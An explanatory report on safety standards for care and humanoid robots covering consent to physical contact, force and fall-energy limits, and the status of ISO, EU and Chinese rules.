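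Parents can agree to contact that helps their child, such as washing or dressing. They should not be allowed to accept a higher risk of injury to the child so that a faster robot can save them time. Because no measured limits exist for children, a developer should start with supervised contact at very low forces.

People with dementia may be able to agree to some things and not others, or to agree in the morning and not in the evening. A relative with legal authority might approve washing, but the person can still push the sponge away. The robot should treat this as a refusal and call a carer. Even a nurse who knows the person has a hard time deciding whether to continue necessary care against their resistance, and a developer can't make that decision in advance.

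Keeping robots away from everyone who is frail would also do harm, because frail people often need the most help. Without a robot, someone who can't get to the toilet alone may wait an hour for a carer. It is better for a clinician to set limits for each person, starting low and checking the person's skin after each session.

A robot that asks for permission can also influence the answer. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that China's science ministry issued guidelines on 30 November calling on developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities to prevent emotional manipulation, improper inducement and over-reliance. A care robot would clearly be manipulating someone if it sounded hurt when they refused a wash.

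### Feeling safe

Under ISO's definition of harm, frightening someone counts only if it damages their health. But fear can easily lead to injury. Pagliarani and colleagues write that a close, rapid approach may startle people, and someone who jumps back from a robot may fall over a chair. They also suggest that one unexplained lunge or spike in force may matter more to people than many uneventful trials. An average comfort score would hide such an event, so they want developers to report rare and extreme behaviour separately.

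*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concerned physical safety, and fewer covered standards or social and ethical questions. Sárosi concludes that trust, data protection and people's perception of safety also affect how safe a robot is.

The speeds people chose for a robot carrying a knife showed that feeling safe is poor evidence of being safe. A specification can still require a robot to signal before it moves towards someone, which adds little burden and reduces the chance of startling them.

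### Which rules apply where

The rules depend on what a robot does and where. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) points out that the same humanoid may come under one standard on a production line and another as a service robot. ISO's industrial robot standard does not cover places open to the public.

| Rule | What it covers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Current, due for replacement |
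| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and professional use | Final draft, unpublished in September 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery placed on the EU market | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Six Chinese national standards | Technical requirements for humanoids | Apply from 1 April 2027 |
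| Nine mandatory Chinese standards | Safety, data and ethics of humanoids | Proposed, with comments open until 9 December 2026 |

### Service robots and "allowed contact"

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) is the current standard for robots in homes. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that assist people physically and robots that carry them. ISO confirmed it in 2020 despite its warning about missing pain and injury data. A manufacturer that wants to permit contact therefore has to find and justify its own limits.

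If the second edition keeps the wording of its 2024 draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, it will also leave much of this to the manufacturer. The draft defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits, and does not mention whether the person being touched has agreed. It defines a "hazardous force" as one that creates an unacceptable risk.

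The draft has clauses on collisions, physical contact during interaction, mental stress and the robot's autonomous decisions. It takes data on approach speeds and ergonomics from other standards, and ISO tells manufacturers to consider whether those figures suit their users, especially older people and children. The draft drops the clauses on robots that carry people and excludes medical devices, so the maker of a robot that lifts patients has to look elsewhere for requirements.

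IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) presents criticism of the update by Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Lee objects that it covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The objection about test methods is slightly too broad, since the 2024 draft has annexes with example tests for braking distance and for robots that board lifts, though it has none for the force of a touch.

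One force limit could hardly suit both a robot that fetches parcels and one that brushes teeth, which is a reasonable argument for leaving numerical limits out of the standard. But a committee could set limits for a few common contacts, such as a hand on the back, and let manufacturers justify departures from them. Without these limits, two companies could allow very different forces on the same shoulder and both claim to follow the standard.

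### Robots that can fall on people

An industrial arm usually becomes safer when it stops. A two-legged robot may fall over if it loses power, so an emergency stop could injure someone. If the centre of mass of a 60 kg humanoid drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules. That is roughly 360 times the 1.3 joules that Thumm and colleagues allow for a blunt impact on a forearm, although a person underneath would absorb only part of that energy.

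The manufacturer has to choose between cutting the power at once and letting the robot move for another second or so while it crouches. Crouching is better if someone is standing next to the robot, and worse if its arm is pressing a person against a wall. A specification should therefore define the safe response for each situation instead of requiring one kind of stop.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is still a committee draft. ISO's proposal for the standard stated that no safety standard for these robots existed or was in development at ISO, although companies were already using them. Part 1 covers the robot, and a later part will cover its integration into a workplace. The scope includes intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but manufacturers have to work out what misuse they can foresee.

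The draft excludes household robots and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. Prather of ASTM, another standards body, warns in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook dynamic stability, emotional influence and untrained users. A humanoid in a family kitchen raises all three issues. ISO has also started work on requirements common to industrial and service robots, but the document, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, was still a working draft in June 2026 and does not cover lifting people.

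### The EU deadline

The Machinery Regulation will apply before most of these standards are ready. According to Le Fil Robotique, a guide for a French trade magazine covered five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published. A manufacturer can still sell a humanoid in the EU, but without a harmonised standard to follow, it must use its own risk assessment and tests to show that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. These include considering the psychological stress that interaction with a machine may cause.

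European standards bodies are preparing standards to fill the gap. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 includes an annex that relates its clauses to the regulation. Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), lists a project to adopt a European version of ISO 25785-1, also connected with the regulation. Until such standards are finished and the EU has listed them, each manufacturer effectively proposes how much harm is acceptable, and market authorities might not examine that proposal until the robot is on sale.

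### China's humanoid standards

In August, China's industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards specifically for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on ethics (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

The first six national standards mainly concern what a robot can do. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they require a humanoid to grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time with one arm, and easily deformed or damaged objects 85% of the time. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable when a robot carries towels but not when it carries hot soup, so the manufacturer still has to decide which objects the robot may carry near people.

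They also recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second when a robot approaches someone, which the newspaper calls a safety red line. A speed limit alone does not limit the energy of a collision. A 60 kg humanoid walking at 0.5 metres per second has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, and a 30 kg one has half as much. If the limit also applied to the arm in the falling example, the arm would arrive after 0.7 seconds, too late for a force of 140 newtons to stop the fall.

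On 2 December, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced a plan to write the mandatory standards and asked for comments in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) calls the standards draft rules, but the ministry's notice only proposes writing them. One standard would cover mechanical safety and could eventually include limits on contact force.

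周 and 张 (2026) report in Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the planned ethics standard would require users to actively confirm intimate physical interaction. Stan (2026) writes in *Humanoid robot ethics standard* that the standard is aimed at humanoids in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services, and that each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so investigators could trace who was responsible for an incident.

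A mandatory rule on consent would go further than ISO's draft definition of allowed contact, but its value will depend on details the drafters have not publicly settled. "Intimate" could mean only sexual contact, or it could include washing and dressing. The "user" of a childcare robot could be the child or the parent. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies, because a robot that had to wait for confirmation could not catch a falling person.

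Manufacturers also influence these decisions in China, where Stan reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. In the United States, the chief executive of Agility Robotics has called for voluntary, industry-led standards instead of binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique notes that this would also serve the company's interests. Manufacturers know best how their robots fail, so excluding them would be a mistake. But regulators could require them to publish which contacts their robots are allowed to make, the force limit for each contact, and which people they tested it on. Someone choosing a robot to wash an elderly parent could then check whether the manufacturer had tested it on anyone over 80.
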